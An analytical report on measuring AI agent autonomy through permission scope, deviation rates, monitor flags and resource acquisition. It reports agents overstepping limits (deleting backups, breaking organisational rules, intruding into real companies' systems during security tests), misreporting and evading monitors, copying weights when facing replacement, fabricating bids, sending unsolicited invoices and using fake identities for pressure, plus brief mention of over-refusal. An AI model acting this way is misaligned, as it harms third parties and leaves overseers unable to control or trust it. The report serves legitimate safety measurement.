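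In 12 short workflows that Yu and colleagues constructed, the average total was 117 with full access, 26 with access limited to the task, and 13 with access on demand. Step-by-step access scored zero by design because each step's needs were specified in advance, whereas a real system would have to predict them. The total grows with the number of steps, so comparisons between long and short jobs should use the average per step.

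### How much access agents have and use

The largest studies of unused access concern people. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.4 million users of business applications, who used 4% of their 3.6 billion permissions (about 1,500 each) over 90 days. Oso has a commercial interest in the problem, and a 90-day study can miss permissions needed only once a year. The figure is still relevant to agents because many companies control agents' access as they do employees'. Oso cites a survey by the security company CyberArk in which 45% of enterprises applied the same privileged-access controls to AI agents as to people.

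Automated systems also have excess permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions. It also cites a study of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which 99.8% had more access than they needed.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside services. GitHub's official MCP server offers an agent over 90 tools, including one that deletes files, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025). An agent that only had to list proposed code changes might use one of these tools, or about 1% of them. Most applications that connect agents to such servers had no easy way to limit the agents to a safe subset of the tools.

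The tools agents use have also become more powerful. Stein's study *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examined about 177,000 publicly available MCP tools. Tools that change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026, as *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) reports. Stein estimated use from downloads, which don't show how often an agent called a tool or what permissions the agent had at the time.

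Skills are add-ons that bundle instructions and scripts for an agent. They can lead the agent to use access that its task doesn't require. Wu and colleagues examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces and found that 6,590 (nearly 10%) did something unauthorised or unnecessary for at least one plausible request. One was supposed to chart the user's working hours, but also collected the user's command history and sent it to an outside account.

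Models also choose excessive access without any such instructions. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. They recorded how often a model used a broad tool within five turns before trying all the narrow ones. Six models did so in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 65% for the small open model Qwen3-8B, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet. A model that chose at random would pick a broad tool half the time on its first try, so the highest rates may reflect indifference to how much access a tool gives more than a preference for broad access.

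Tool failures made the problem worse. In a test where the narrow tools returned temporary errors, such as a lost connection, GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool at the outset in only five cases, but in 35 it switched to one after trying two narrow tools. Measuring only when all tools work could therefore underestimate use beyond need.

Models did better in Xu's tests, where they had to choose among several sufficient grants. In 99% of 1,708 decisions, six leading models chose a grant that couldn't be trimmed. But in 22% of the decisions, another option was at least as good on all four measures of reach.

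In a survey for the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), 53% of organisations said their agents had exceeded their intended permissions. A company that sells security for agents commissioned the survey. The answers also depend on which permissions each organisation intended, which it may never have written down.

### How many agents have safeguards

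From its sample of nearly a million tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.

Both figures are probably too high, because Claude labelled the calls and sometimes marked a human as involved when none was. For example, a transcript may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Some errors could also go the other way, since Anthropic can't see safeguards that its customers apply elsewhere.

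Even if the 80% figure is accurate, it covers very different arrangements. An agent with restricted permissions might be blocked from a single folder or limited to one. The two figures also imply that at least 7% of the calls came from agents with a safeguard but no human in the loop. About 200,000 calls came from agents with no visible safeguard.

### Does scope measure autonomy or exposure?

An agent with all ten permissions in the earlier example might ask its user before every action, while another with only the three it needs might repair code all night without asking anyone. The second agent operates more independently despite its much narrower scope. By this argument, permission scope measures exposure, meaning how much could go wrong, and is a poor measure of autonomy. Anthropic's ratings of tool calls, in which risk and autonomy often diverged, support this view.

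The argument is correct about exercised autonomy, but scope still limits what an unsupervised agent can do. An agent without access to the production database can't delete customer records, whether by mistake or because an attacker has deceived it. Approval gives much weaker protection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a controlled study of 113 people without professional software backgrounds, participants had approved most of the excessive actions that went through. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) therefore recommends deriving permissions from the task, so that an agent asked to fix a failing test can't also change the system that releases the software.

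Another advantage of scope is that people can examine it before the agent runs. Xu calculated the reach of each permission from published tables, and Sharma and colleagues tested security systems without running the agent they were meant to control. For coding agents, *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that some configuration files list the actions an agent may take without asking, so researchers can compare thousands of projects. Scope also depends on the product's defaults. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 agents, found that OpenCode allows almost everything inside the project folder unless the user changes the settings.

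People often can't learn the full scope of an agent's permissions in advance. A skill runs with whatever access the agent already has, and *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026), which examined 6,309 marketplace listings, found that most of this access isn't declared in a form that users can inspect before installation. An MCP server can add a tool in an update, and most applications will make it available to the agent automatically. Outsiders may not be able to see the permissions at all. Of more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 apps that Longo and colleagues found, only 1,069 disclosed both a description and a list of permissions. Permissions also fail to limit an agent that gains access beyond what it was granted, for instance by finding a password in a file.

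Scope comes closer to measuring autonomy if it counts only the permissions an agent can use without asking. With permissions weighted, the agent that asks before every action then scores 0 instead of 100, and the one that works all night with three permissions scores 3. If the first agent had to ask only before using its three heaviest permissions, it would score 19. The full score of 100 is still worth reporting as well, because a user who approves requests without reading them exposes the company to everything the agent has permission to do.

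## Is departing from instructions a sign of autonomy, and how is it measured?

An agent may have permission to change a customer database but be instructed to leave it alone. If it changes the database anyway, it deviates, which means it goes against or beyond its instructions. One view is that deviation shows the agent has started to direct itself, and another is that the agent has just gone wrong.

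### Two views of obedience

On the first view, a machine that carries out every order exactly, like a washing machine, is automated rather than autonomous, because nothing in its behaviour suggests that it is guided by anything but the orders. When an agent departs from its orders, something other than its user must be directing it.

On the second view, a deviation is either an error or a sign of misalignment, meaning that the agent is pursuing something other than what people want from it. An obedient agent can still have discretion over whatever its instructions leave open. This fits Anthropic's description of an agent's role as "deciding for itself how to achieve what users want". Claude Code made most of the execution decisions in the sessions Anthropic studied, presumably without disobeying anyone in most of those sessions.

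Suppose a shop's customers can't pay online, and the owner tells an agent to "fix the site". The agent rewrites the payment page, replaces the software behind it and moves the site to a new hosting company. These are large decisions, but none of them clearly goes against the instruction, so on the first view the agent shows little autonomy. Now suppose the owner instead says "change the phone number on the contact page and touch nothing else", and the agent also corrects the number at the bottom of the home page. On the first view, this agent is more autonomous than the one that rebuilt the site, which is hard to accept.

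The vague instruction is also a problem for the second view, because it's unclear what fully obeying "fix the site" would mean. An agent that deletes the shop's order history to make the site faster has arguably followed the words. Whether it deviated depends on what the owner took for granted, and an observer has to guess more of the owner's assumptions when the instruction is shorter.

The second view still seems closer to the truth. A faulty program that edits a random page departs from its instructions, but we wouldn't call it self-directed. A deviation is evidence of self-direction only if the agent understood the instruction and had a reason to depart from it. Even then, it shows that the agent exercised more autonomy than it was granted, not how much it exercised in total.

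### Kinds of deviation

| Kind | Instruction | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit prohibition | "Don't touch the payment code" | Edits the payment code |
| Exceeding the task's scope | "Fix the broken link" | Fixes it and deletes some old pages |
| Substituting another goal | "Report why sales fell" | Writes the report to protect another AI model from blame |
| Leaving out a required step | "Test the checkout, then publish" | Publishes without testing |
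| Defying the letter to serve the purpose | "Restore last night's backup" | Finds that backup corrupted and restores the one before |

Goal substitution is the closest to what the first view means by self-direction, because the agent changes its goal, not only how it pursues it. In case studies on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes models that acted on a motivation of their own against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker.

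Omissions are easy to miss when the agent reports on its own work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to update a set of software tests. It deleted one test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted them all.

The owner would probably be glad that the agent restored the older backup. If this is counted like the other deviations, an agent with good judgement will look worse than one that restores a corrupted file because someone told it to. But an agent's claim to be serving the user's purpose isn't enough to excuse a deviation, since agents often give that reason for breaking rules they should have kept. A better test is whether the person with authority over the instruction would approve if they knew the facts.

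An agent sometimes breaks one instruction to follow another. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, 2025) contains 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with an ethical, legal or safety constraint. Each scenario has one version that directly demands the outcome and another that only creates pressure to perform well, so researchers can separate violations under orders from self-directed ones. Violation rates for 12 models ranged from 0.0% to 62.8%, and most were at least 25%.

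It can also be unclear whether a limit is an instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. Other cases involved data that Claude could properly reach only with an access token or a fee. The known cases had minimal real-world impact. An agent that gets around a technical barrier has disobeyed only if the barrier was meant to forbid something, and the barrier may instead be just a shortcoming of the tool.

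### Choosing the denominator

A count of deviations means little without the number of chances the agent had to deviate. The most useful rate is

D = occasions on which the agent deviated / occasions on which deviation was possible

A possible occasion for departing from instructions needs a narrow definition. An agent that can edit files could delete them at any moment, so under the broadest definition every step would count. A workable rule is to count an occasion when the agent could depart from its instructions and the situation gives it some reason to, such as a missing approval that blocks the task. For omissions, each required step is an occasion. Repeated attempts to get past the same obstacle should count as one occasion.

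Two invented agents show how much the denominator matters:

| | Agent A monitors a system | Agent B repairs software |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 50 hours | 5 hours |
| Actions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Occasions | 10 | 100 |
| Deviations | 5 | 10 |
| Deviations per hour | 0.1 | 2 |
| Deviations per action | 0.05% | 1% |
| Deviations per occasion | 50% | 10% |

Agent B departs from its instructions 20 times as often as Agent A per hour and per action, but Agent A does so five times as often in situations that give it an incentive to. Agent A's long stretches of routine checks lower its hourly and per-action rates. Agent B's hourly rate would also rise if it simply worked faster.

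Researchers can fix the number of occasions for overreach in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants supervised an agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's goals required 11 actions. The other seven went too far, either by doing something extra, such as phoning the airport, or by looking at something extra, such as bank activity to help with a trip budget. If all 18 went ahead, the overreach rate would be 39% per action and 100% per occasion. Adding 100 routine actions would cut the per-action rate to 6% and leave the per-occasion rate unchanged.

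### Tests that create the occasions

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often coding agents exceed the scope of harmless requests in *Overeager Coding Agents*. They count an action as overeager if the prompt doesn't authorise it, even implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a sensitive place, such as the folder that holds login keys. In one scenario, the user casually asks the agent to tidy a folder containing two junk files, two project files and a backup with the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four products tested deleted the backup.

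Qu and colleagues also ran pairs of prompts that were identical except for a passage stating what the user had consented to. In these scenarios, Claude Code's rate of overeager behavior was 17.1% without the passage and zero with it. They conclude that an agent given an explicit scope stops working out the limits for itself and matches its actions to the text. A test that spells out the limits may therefore reveal little about how an agent handles an instruction that doesn't, such as "fix the site".

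The product affected the rate even more than the model did. Across the full set of about 7,500 runs, OpenHands, which asks before continuing, had rates of 0.2–4.5%, while the other three products had rates of 5.4–27.7%. With the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the product.

In *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), every run with a rule gives the agent an occasion to break it. The test has 97 scenarios in seven fictional organisations, each with a task that the agent can't complete without breaking a rule. For example, a user might want a payment sent when the finance procedure requires two signatures and the payment has only one. Nobody is available to approve it, so the agent has to either stop short and report back or break the rule. Software checks whether the protected item changed, so the measurement doesn't rely on the agent's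 report.

The 12 models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs when it was in an internal document, but in only 4.7% when the user stated the same rule in the request. The researchers then made the agents more persistent, by telling them to see the task through and sending them back to work up to six times if they stopped. The rates rose to 43.6% and 8.5%, respectively.

Few of these violations happened because the agent didn't know the rule. In 98.3% of document-rule violations under persistence, the rule was in the agent's context before it first used a work tool. In a sample that another model judged, the agent had usually written the rule down before breaking it, and in 83% of the violations under persistence it gave the user's goal as its reason.

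Lee and colleagues describe this as over-following instructions. It counts against the view that deviation reveals self-direction, because the agents were obeying the user when they broke the organisation's rules, and they broke them more often when someone pressed them harder to do what the user had asked.

These results also show that a rate per action can mislead. Persistence raised the median number of tool calls per run from 22 to 41. Dividing the violation rates for document rules by these medians gives roughly 1.5 violations per 100 calls without persistence and 1.1 with it. This looks like an improvement of about a quarter, even though the share of occasions on which the agents broke the rule rose by a third.

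A low deviation rate can also be misleading. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, often used no work tools, so it kept some rules only because it did nothing. Lee and colleagues detect this with a control version of each scenario in which the same action is allowed. *DelegationBench* (2026) cites research in which models often refused authorised actions that merely looked risky. A deviation rate is much easier to interpret alongside the share of permitted actions that the agent carries out.

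*DelegationBench* also summarises AuthorizationBench, a test of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents exceeded their authority in 10.5–26.6% of runs, depending on the model and set-up. Ordinary pressure to finish the work caused more of these violations than instructions planted by an attacker did, and agents that asked the user first overstepped less often.

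### Deviations in real work

The percentages from these tests don't predict how often agents deviate in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately filled the tests with opportunities to deviate. Zhang, of the research organisation Transluce, instead examined 8,600 real coding sessions from the public SWE-chat collection and Transluce's own staff. Zhang used a language model to search the sessions for monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens the checks on its work without the user's permission, and overselling, in which it makes the work sound more complete or certain than it is. Cases counted as severe if they were blatant and persistent or had significant consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to a live product.

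| Severe cases, as a share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling | 1.8% | 0.1% |

A rate per session can't show why the two collections differ. The agents at Transluce may have behaved better, or they may have had fewer occasions to misbehave, for instance because their tasks were easier or their users had set up fewer checks to evade.

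The same behaviour can look far rarer when it is measured per completion (a single output from the model) instead of per session. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. If exactly 0.01% of completions were violations, scattered at random, and each session had 200 completions, about 2% of sessions would contain at least one violation, which is close to the session rate of 1.9%.

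### What a billion checks show

Anthropic's figures for August 2026 cover far more activity. Anthropic checked over a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 50,000, or at least 20,000 in total. It also flagged one or two in every thousand activities for review. With so many decisions, most must have been routine steps rather than the consequential choices that decision attribution tries to count.

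A block prevents an action and a flag marks a record for someone to review, but neither shows that an agent departed from its instructions. A monitor designed to detect danger may block a risky command that the user explicitly requested and allow a harmless edit that the user had forbidden. Block counts can also overstate the number of incidents, because an agent that is blocked and then tries four similar commands could add five blocks to the total.

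Flags are especially hard to interpret when real deviations are rare. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 activities and deviate in 50 of them. A monitor catches 40 of the 50 but also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other activities, or about 100. That makes about 140 flags, or 1.4 per thousand activities, which is within the range Anthropic reported. But only about 29% of the flags are real deviations, and the monitor misses ten others. A stricter monitor could double the number of flags even if the agents behaved the same way.

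To turn flags into an estimate of deviations, Anthropic would need to know the share of flags that reviewers confirm and the share of real deviations that the monitor misses. It can estimate the missed share by planting known examples or replaying past incidents. When Anthropic tried new monitors on three of its models' intrusions into outside systems, one monitor that reads a model's written reasoning missed the most serious case because the reasoning described the environment as simulated and the actions as harmless.

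### The intrusions during cybersecurity tests

The intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left a connection open. In four incidents, comprising seven runs, Claude models entered real organisations' systems. According to Anthropic's September 2026 assessment, none of the prompts stated which systems were in scope.

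Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because the practice network could reach it and its name nearly matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked whether the model had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had no authorisation. Anthropic also replayed the run with altered evidence. Further proof that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model acted against the company from about 69% to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero.

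Claude Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence on its own, judged that 79% of it came from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly acknowledged that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. Stronger hints that they were real made it more likely to mention possible harm but did not significantly change what it did. In replays, the model stopped at once 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three more steps had followed the reminder. Its recent activity seems to have influenced it more than the reminder did.

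The other two models lost access to their intended targets partway through. An internal research model tested whether the internet it had found was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. It stopped in only 5.5% of replays from that moment, so the original outcome may have been luck. But when Anthropic added a permitted way to end a broken task, the model always used it soon after losing its target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort, but the command failed because of another set-up mistake. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run.

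Whether these models deviated depends on what counts as the instruction. On a literal reading, they arguably didn't, since the prompts put no system off limits and "you have no internet access" was a false description, not a prohibition. Most security professionals would probably say that permission to attack a practice target never covers strangers' systems, and that the models therefore exceeded the task's unstated scope. The models' beliefs also matter. If a model sincerely believed that everything was simulated, it made a mistake about the facts, while Opus 4.7 correctly identified the company as real but was wrong about its permission.

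Anthropic's first account of the incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), treated them as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had said they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had decided that it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the incidents to the models' biased reasoning about the evidence and their recklessness in pursuing the task. It also found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the exercise or tried to hide what it had done.

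That makes the incidents weak evidence of self-direction in the strong sense, because the models pursued the goal they were given far too single-mindedly. They did have a great deal of autonomy in the ordinary sense, choosing their own methods for 10 to 34 hours of active work per run. The work would have lasted just as long if the models had never left the practice systems.

Even the number of incidents found depended on how Anthropic searched. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three, and staff found the fourth only when they gathered more records for METR, which is investigating independently. A later scan of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, is almost useless as a deviation rate because in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to reach an outside system.

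Anthropic came closer to a rate per occasion by building a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside a stated scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models took such actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. They still went outside the scope in their instructions, but their behaviour in the simulation may not show what they would do on a real network.

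## How can an agent's acquisition of resources be measured?

An agent can gain resources, such as a password or an account on someone else's server, by deviating from its instructions. It can also gain them while following its instructions, for example when a company asks it to open an advertising account. The resources that matter most are money, computing power, accounts, credentials such as passwords and access keys, copies of the agent itself, and influence over people.

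The basic measure is the net change in what the agent controls between the start of a job and some later time. An agent controls a resource if it can use the resource without anyone approving each use. The record should also show whether each gain was authorised by someone entitled to do so, and whether the agent keeps it after the job ends.

Suppose a shop owner gives an agent $500 and asks it to run an advertising campaign for a month:

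| Resource | Gained during the campaign | Authorised? | A week after it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $150, after paying for the adverts | Yes | Back with the owner |
| Computing power | One rented server | Yes | Shut down |
| Accounts | One advertising account | Yes | Still open |
| Credentials | An administrator's password, found in a file | No | Still works |
| Copies | Five subagents | Yes | Stopped |
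| People | A designer on a monthly contract | No | Still under contract |

The owner would mainly want to know about the password and the contract, which are unauthorised and outlast the job. A dollar total would hide this, because the password has no price even though it could give the agent access to the whole business. The gains are also separate from the permissions the agent had at the start.

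### Paying its own way

Nearly every agent today runs only as long as someone pays for its computing power. An agent that could earn enough to pay for its own computing power and keep its own software running would no longer depend on the people who started it. This is the main reason to treat resource acquisition as a measure of autonomy. Such an agent would be self-sufficient in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense. If nobody could shut it down, it would also come close to the strictest sense of autonomy, in which no one retains authority over the agent.

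A simple way to measure this is to divide an agent's income by its running costs. If the ratio is at least 1, the agent can pay for itself. If it is lower, the agent's money runs out after

balance / (daily costs − daily income)

days. An agent that has $200, costs $10 a day and earns $6 a day can continue for 200 ÷ 4 = 50 days.

Money alone wouldn't make most agents independent. An agent built on a commercial model also depends on the company that runs the model, which can close the account. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI therefore also test whether agents can set up copies of a model on other computers.

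### Do resources serve almost any goal?

An agent might gather resources even if nobody asked it to, because money and computing power help with almost any goal. Staying in operation is also useful for most goals, because an agent can't achieve much after someone shuts it down.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Turner and colleagues make this argument mathematical. They define an agent's power in terms of how well it could do, on average, across many possible goals. The calculation uses the average optimal value, which *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines as

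V\*(s, γ) = the average of V\*ᵣ(s, γ) over all goals R

Here s is the agent's situation and R is a goal, expressed as a reward for each outcome. V\*ᵣ is the reward an agent with that goal could expect if it acted perfectly, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The average gives more weight to goals that are more likely. Power is this average, rescaled to leave out the reward for the situation the agent is already in.

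Empowerment is a related measure that doesn't require specifying goals. *Empowerment* (2013) defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what it later observes, which is the most information those observations could carry about its actions. An agent whose actions change nothing has zero bits of empowerment. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, an agent that can bring about any one of N distinguishable outcomes at will has log₂ N bits.

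Suppose an agent has to book one trip to one of four cities, and the trips cost $100, $200, $300 and $400. Each of four equally likely goals gives a reward of 1 for one city and 0 for the others. The agent sees a confirmation of its booking. γ has no effect because there is only one reward.

| Budget | Cities it can afford | Empowerment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 1 | 0 bits | 0.25 |
| $200 | 2 | 1 bit | 0.50 |
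| $400 | 4 | 2 bits | 1.00 |
| $800 | 4 | 2 bits | 1.00 |

With $200, the agent can satisfy two of the four goals, so its power is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that situations with more options give an agent more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best policy.

The main objection is that these results concern perfect agents with goals drawn from a wide range, whereas developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. Suppose 97% of the goals favour the $100 city and 1% favour each of the others. Power is then 0.97 with $100 and 1.00 with $400, so the extra money hardly matters. Another weakness, shown in the last row of the table, is that more money adds nothing once an agent has enough for its task, and getting it takes time. An agent that only has to repair auth.ts has little use for a second server. Turner and colleagues themselves found that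 an option with more power isn't always more likely to be the best one.

I think the objection is strong for short, well-defined jobs and much weaker for open-ended ones. For example, if the instruction is to make as much money as possible, the agent never has enough.

Neither measure is practical for a whole commercial agent, because nobody can list every outcome it could cause or every goal it might have. The result also depends on how finely the analyst distinguishes outcomes. An agent that can leave any balance between $0 and $1,000 in an account has about 10 bits of empowerment if the analyst counts in whole dollars and almost 17 if in cents.

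*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) makes the idea easier to apply by measuring "effective empowerment", the influence that an agent's actual choices have on later states, rather than the influence it could have. If the travel agent has $400 but always books the same city, its empowerment is 2 bits and its effective empowerment is zero.

### Can agents copy themselves?

Early tests of autonomous replication covered only parts of the process, such as copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from one machine to another or starting a basic successor agent. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published a much broader set of tests. AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks, which cover four abilities that an agent would need:

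| Ability | Example of a task family |
|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Sign up for a cloud-computing account |
| Obtaining model weights | Copy weights out of a protected system |
| Replicating onto computers | Set up working copies across a network |
| Persistence | Maintain control of several machines |

The institute ran the tests in a closed environment, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. Of the seven models it tested, the best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine families. The score was the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If attempts are independent, a model needs to succeed only about 7% of the time to score above 50%, because 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

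The models were good at using cloud providers' websites and making cryptocurrency payments, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed the kind of identity check that banks use. Some failures may understate what the models could do, because a few models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to finish.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares models on 11 of the 20 families. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They still did worst at setting up copies and keeping access to the computers that ran them.

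An agent that succeeds at each task separately may still fail at the whole process. If an agent had a 60% chance of completing each of four independent stages, it would complete all four about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The institute therefore considers failure more informative than success, because a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate.

The newest results, in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), cover the whole process of self-replication. Agents could set up working copies of a model on other machines without human help, and some of those copies could do the same. The machines were deliberately easy to hack and had no active defences. The commercial models copied a freely available model instead of themselves, because they have no access to their own weights.

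While scores were rising, companies gave these tests less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally included autonomous replication among its thresholds for requiring stronger safeguards. Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so a high score no longer delays a release.

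### Would they try?

The agents in the replication tests were told what to do, so the tests measured ability and not inclination. The AI Security Institute points out that even a perfect score on RepliBench wouldn't show that a model would attempt to replicate on its own. When the institute published its trends report, it had no evidence of a model spontaneously attempting to replicate.

Other researchers have tried to measure inclination by giving agents a reason to replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two scenarios. In one, the agent has to balance the load across a group of servers. In the other, an automated process keeps shutting down the services the agent has deployed. Counting copies alone would be misleading in the first scenario, because the task may require the agent to start another copy. The copy is an unauthorised gain if the agent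 exceeds its quota or has been told not to expand.

Air and colleagues cite two earlier studies of whether models are inclined to replicate themselves. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one at Transluce, found that more than half of the models they tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure. Like deviation rates from tests, these results don't predict how often agents would try to replicate in ordinary work.

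Agents have also gained resources without permission when nobody was testing for it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* found that during a July 2026 cybersecurity exercise with access to the open internet, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes the institute's description of the worst case, in which an agent created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to approve malicious code. A record of acquisitions would list the identities as unauthorised gains and the pressure as an attempt to gain influence over a person. The agent was apparently still trying to solve the exercise, so the incident is better evidence that agents will gather resources for an assigned task than that they want independence.

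### Running a simulated business

Money is the easiest resource to score. *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests whether agents stay coherent over long periods by having them run a simulated vending-machine business. The paper notes that the task also involves acquiring capital, an ability that people could misuse.

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, an agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. Some suppliers try to cheat it, and some customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. GPT-6 Astra reached $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 reached $11,182. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the best agent's result, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

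The balance leaves out the cost of running the agent. A run produces 60–100 million tokens of output, which would cost $1,200–2,000 at an illustrative price of $20 per million. The best agents would still have made a profit after subtracting this cost, but this calculation excludes the cost of the text they read.

The balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids while building its $11,182 balance. That gain would be hard to call authorised if the suppliers were real, though the agent might then have behaved differently. Slides from an Andon Labs conference talk, published by AI Engineer (2026), include a case in which Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation.

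*AutoVend* (2026) surveys newer simulations, including a supermarket and a group of online shops that share a warehouse. Some of these simulations trace gains and losses to particular actions, which could let researchers separate money earned honestly from money gained by deception.

### Running a real business

Agents have done much worse with real customers. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), a startup gave each of seven agents $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. Together they earned nothing from customers, spent about $360 and used around $2,800 of computing. Computing averaged about $400 per agent, so $300 would have paid for only about 54 of the 72 hours.

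Almost every agent spent most of the 72 hours asleep, and one slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Anyone who measured the time since a person last stepped in would have recorded a long autonomous run.

An agent based on Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices. If the recipients had paid, the agent would easily have ranked first by money earned. The instruction to make as much money as possible didn't forbid the invoices, but nobody with authority over the recipients' money had agreed to pay, so any income from them should count as unauthorised.

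Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, from December 2026, tested newer models in the same way. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each ran five businesses, with $1,000 per business, and that all 15 lost money. The last column of the table shows the share of its spending that each model earned back, calculated as its revenue divided by its revenue plus its losses.

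| Model | Average loss per business | Sales | Spending earned back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | 0 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | 11 | 41% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | 1 | 9% |

Astra ranked first because it spent very little. The share of spending earned back is a better measure of whether an agent could support itself, and Fable was well ahead on it while Astra was last. None of the figures include the cost of computing, so all three models were further from covering their costs than they appear in the table.

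Neither ranking matches how independently the models worked. Faisal describes Neon as the most independent because it completed tasks that the others passed to a person, while Astra asked for human help 21 times. Neon also lost the most money and twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms. With only five businesses per model and just over three days of trading, the order could easily change in another test.

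### Authorised gains and work that gains nothing

An agent can control many resources without being very autonomous. A company might let an agent spend a million dollars a month on advertising under fixed rules, with a person approving each campaign. A research agent can use thousands of processors overnight and release them all in the morning. Using resources on this scale can still go wrong, but the amount used is a poor measure of how independently the agent acts.

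The total amount of money agents handle will probably grow as people adopt tools that let agents make transactions, even if no agent ever takes anything without permission. For its trends report, the AI Security Institute classified more than 1,000 public sets of financial tools for agents. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new sets let agents carry out transactions, such as transferring assets, rather than only read data.

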